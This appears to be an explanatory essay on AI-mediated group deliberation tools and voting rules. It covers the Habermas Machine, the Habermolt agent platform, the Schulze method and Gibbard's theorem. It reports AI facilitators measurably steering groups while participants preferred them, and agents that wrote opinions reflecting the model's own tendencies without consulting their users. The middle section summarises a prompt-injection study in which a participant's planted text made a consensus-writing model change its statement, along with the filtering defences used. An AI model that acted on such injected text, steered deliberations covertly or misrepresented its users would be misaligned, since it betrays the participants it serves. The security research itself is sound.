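Google DeepMind's *Habermas Machine* uses the Schulze method to help groups find common ground. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with more than 5,000 people in the UK, usually in groups of five (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

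Each participant privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts statements that the group might endorse. A second model, the *personalised reward model*, takes one participant's opinion and one statement at a time and predicts how highly that person would rank the statement. The Schulze method then picks a winner from the predicted rankings. According to *habermas machine*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, the system drafts 16 candidates for each simulated election and runs several elections to obtain four statements.

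The participants rank those four statements themselves, and the Schulze method again picks the winner. They write criticisms of the winning statement, the machine drafts revised statements, and the group votes again. Participants can therefore vote only on statements that have already won a simulated election.

Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were not professionals, though they could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) attributes the high levels of endorsement mainly to the simulated election. The election combines predicted rankings with a voting rule, so this finding does not show that the Schulze method did better than another rule would have.

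The designers chose a rule that is independent of clones so that very similar statements would not split the vote. But the guarantee applies only if every ballot ranks the similar statements next to each other. The reward model scores each statement separately, so a slightly reworded copy can get a different score, and a third statement can rank between the two. The reward model is also trained on many people's rankings with the Bradley–Terry method. If people who write similar opinions disagree about the statements, its prediction for each person may again be a Borda-style compromise.

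A voting rule can only choose among the statements that the machine drafts. The 2024 system prevented exact repeats but had no mechanism to make the candidates diverse. Tessler and colleagues also warn that the predicted rankings may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. They suggest letting participants see and correct these rankings.

### Can participants steer the result?

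Besides voting insincerely, a participant in this process can exaggerate an opinion or a criticism. Tessler and colleagues found that the revised statements gave minority opinions 36 per cent of the weight, although minorities made up 29 per cent of the participants on average. That could reward people for exaggerating their objections, but the experiments did not test whether it does. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine assumes sincere input and that repeated use could teach people how to manipulate it. They call for researchers to test for this by deliberately attacking the system.

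Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test in *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy*. They studied *prompt injection*, in which a participant submits text meant to make a language model abandon its instructions. They took opinions on 62 policy questions from the Habermas Machine experiments, replaced one person's opinion with such a text, and asked other, smaller models to write the group's statement.

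With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the attack changed the statement's position in roughly 26 to 39 per cent of cases on most groups of topics. This counts any change between supporting the policy, opposing it and being ambiguous, including changes the attacker did not intend. Direct instructions worked better than emotional appeals or invented statistics. Some of the changes might have happened without any trick, because each attack also replaced a sincere opinion, which can reverse the majority in a group divided three to two. In a separate test on statements by Swiss political candidates, attacks sometimes succeeded even with more than 30 contributors.

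Gudiño and colleagues then filtered out suspicious texts, reduced each remaining opinion to a position and a list of reasons, and trained the model to follow the majority. When they left out ambiguous statements, this cut the attacks' success rate to almost zero. They expect more sophisticated attacks to reveal further weaknesses.

Their test had no reward model and no election. In the full Habermas Machine, a statement that pleased only the attacker would probably lose, because the other four participants' predicted and real rankings would count against it. The elections would help less if the injected text influenced every draft, since voters could then choose only among slanted statements.

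Participants' approval is weak evidence that a system treats them fairly. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) reports two experiments in which 879 people discussed how to divide real money among charities. AI facilitators measurably steered the groups and did not significantly improve consensus, yet participants preferred discussions with a facilitator. They most often cited inclusiveness as the reason, although participation was no more equal. The facilitators guided conversations and did not hold elections, so the result applies only indirectly to the Habermas Machine.

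### Habermolt: agents that write and vote

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform on which AI agents deliberate for their users. Each agent interviews its user, writes an opinion, may propose statements, and ranks everyone's statements. The Schulze method picks the winner. Because agents can both propose statements and rank them, an agent could use its ranking to promote its own statement.

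Low and colleagues compared ten ways to produce a statement, using ten of the platform's deliberations. Two AI judges decided whether each statement represented a user better than one written by a single call to a language model. Statements chosen by the Schulze method won 62 per cent of one judge's clear verdicts and 93 per cent of the other's. Those chosen by applying the Bradley–Terry method to the same rankings won 57 and 88 per cent. Every agent ranks every statement, so the Bradley–Terry order should match the Borda order, and this is in effect a comparison of Schulze with Borda. The difference is small and, with only ten deliberations, could be due to chance.

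The comparison used ordinary rankings, and Low and colleagues report no test of deliberate manipulation. Users may connect agents running any model with any instructions, so someone could tell an agent to bury the strongest rival statement.

The platform also inserts each new statement at the middle of every existing ranking until the agents review it. The statement starts ahead of anything that most agents rank in the lower half, though none of them has read it. It can beat a Condorcet winner that some agents rank first and a majority rank just below the middle. A copy of an existing statement also enters at the middle rather than next to the original, so the two are not yet clones on the ballots and the Schulze method's protection does not apply.

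Inaccurate ballots may currently be a bigger problem than strategic ones. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the same phrase, which suggests that the agents were partly expressing the language model's own tendencies. Only 8 of 91 users had ever revised an opinion. The operator also influences the votes by instructing the platform's own agents to rank vague statements low.

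### How much burying still achieves

Neither the Schulze method nor a maximal lottery is strategyproof. Suppose 45 voters rank Y, X, Z, 35 rank X, Y, Z, and 20 rank Z, X, Y. X is the Condorcet winner, but Y's supporters bury it by falsely ranking it below Z.

| Rule | Everyone sincere | All 45 of Y's supporters bury X | Fewest liars who can make Y win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | X | Y | 11 |
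| Schulze method | X | Y | 36 |
| Maximal lottery | X | X 60%, Y 30%, Z 10% | – |
| Instant runoff | X | X | – |
| Random dictatorship | Y 45%, X 35%, Z 20% | No change | – |

Burying works under the Schulze method because it creates a cycle in which X's victory over Y is the weakest link. But it requires more than three times as many voters to lie as under the Borda count. Under the maximal lottery, the lie gives Y some chance of winning but also risks electing Z. If Y's supporters value Y at 1 and Z at 0, they gain on average only if they value X at less than 0.75.

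Holliday and colleagues found Minimax and Split Cycle the hardest rules to manipulate overall, but both would also elect Y if all 45 lied. *Minimax* elects the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. *Split Cycle*, which Holliday and Pacuit derived from their weaker version of Arrow's condition, ignores the weakest victory in each cycle and elects whatever remains undefeated.

### Gibbard's theorem on voting with chance

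In 1977, Gibbard extended his theorem to rules that use chance, requiring that no false ballot could raise a voter's expected utility, whatever values the voter gives the options. Every rule that meets this requirement is a lottery over rules that depend on only one voter's ballot and rules whose winner is always one of the same two options. If there are at least three options, and the rule must never pick one that everyone ranks below another, the only rule left is random dictatorship, which draws one voter, possibly with unequal chances, and elects that voter's top choice.

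For the five voters, random dictatorship elects blue 60 per cent of the time and red 40 per cent. Clones of red would split red's 40 per cent, so they cannot lower blue's chance. If the rule adopts the drawn voter's whole ranking, it also satisfies a version of Arrow's condition, since the chance that red ranks above blue depends only on how voters compare those two.

A rule can resist lying and still be vulnerable to clones. Another strategyproof rule draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. If the options are blue, red and one inferior clone of red, blue wins two of the three possible votes, so its chance of winning is about 67 per cent. If red has eight inferior clones, blue appears in only 9 of the 45 possible pairs, and its chance falls to 20 per cent.

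The main drawback of random dictatorship is that it has no way of finding a compromise. If one person in a thousand wants a chatbot to insult its users, one answer in a thousand will be an insult, however much everyone else objects. The pessimistic median doesn't pick a dictator at random and is nearly strategyproof, but only on the assumption that people's preferences have a simple structure.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest that a language model already resembles a random dictatorship before training on human feedback. The model imitates the people who wrote its training text, and each writer's influence depends on how much they wrote. The analogy is loose, but it implies that anyone who publishes a lot of text has extra votes.

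### The rules compared

Gibbard's theorem implies that no rule for three or more options can both be strategyproof and always elect the Condorcet winner. Procaccia and colleagues designed the weighted training in the table for near-duplicates.

| Rule | Result for the five voters | Independent of clones | Satisfies Arrow's condition | Always elects the Condorcet winner | Strategyproof | Uses intensity |
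|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Red | No | No | No | No | Roughly, through ranks |
| Weighted training | Red | Only if voters value the copies almost equally | No | No | No | Roughly, through ranks |
| Maximal lottery | Blue | Yes | Only in a version for lotteries | Yes | No | No |
| Schulze method | Blue | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Split Cycle | Blue | Yes | Only in a weaker version | Yes | No | No |
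| Minimax | Blue | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Instant runoff | Blue | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Random dictatorship | Blue 60%, red 40% | Yes | Only in a version for random rankings | No | Yes | No |
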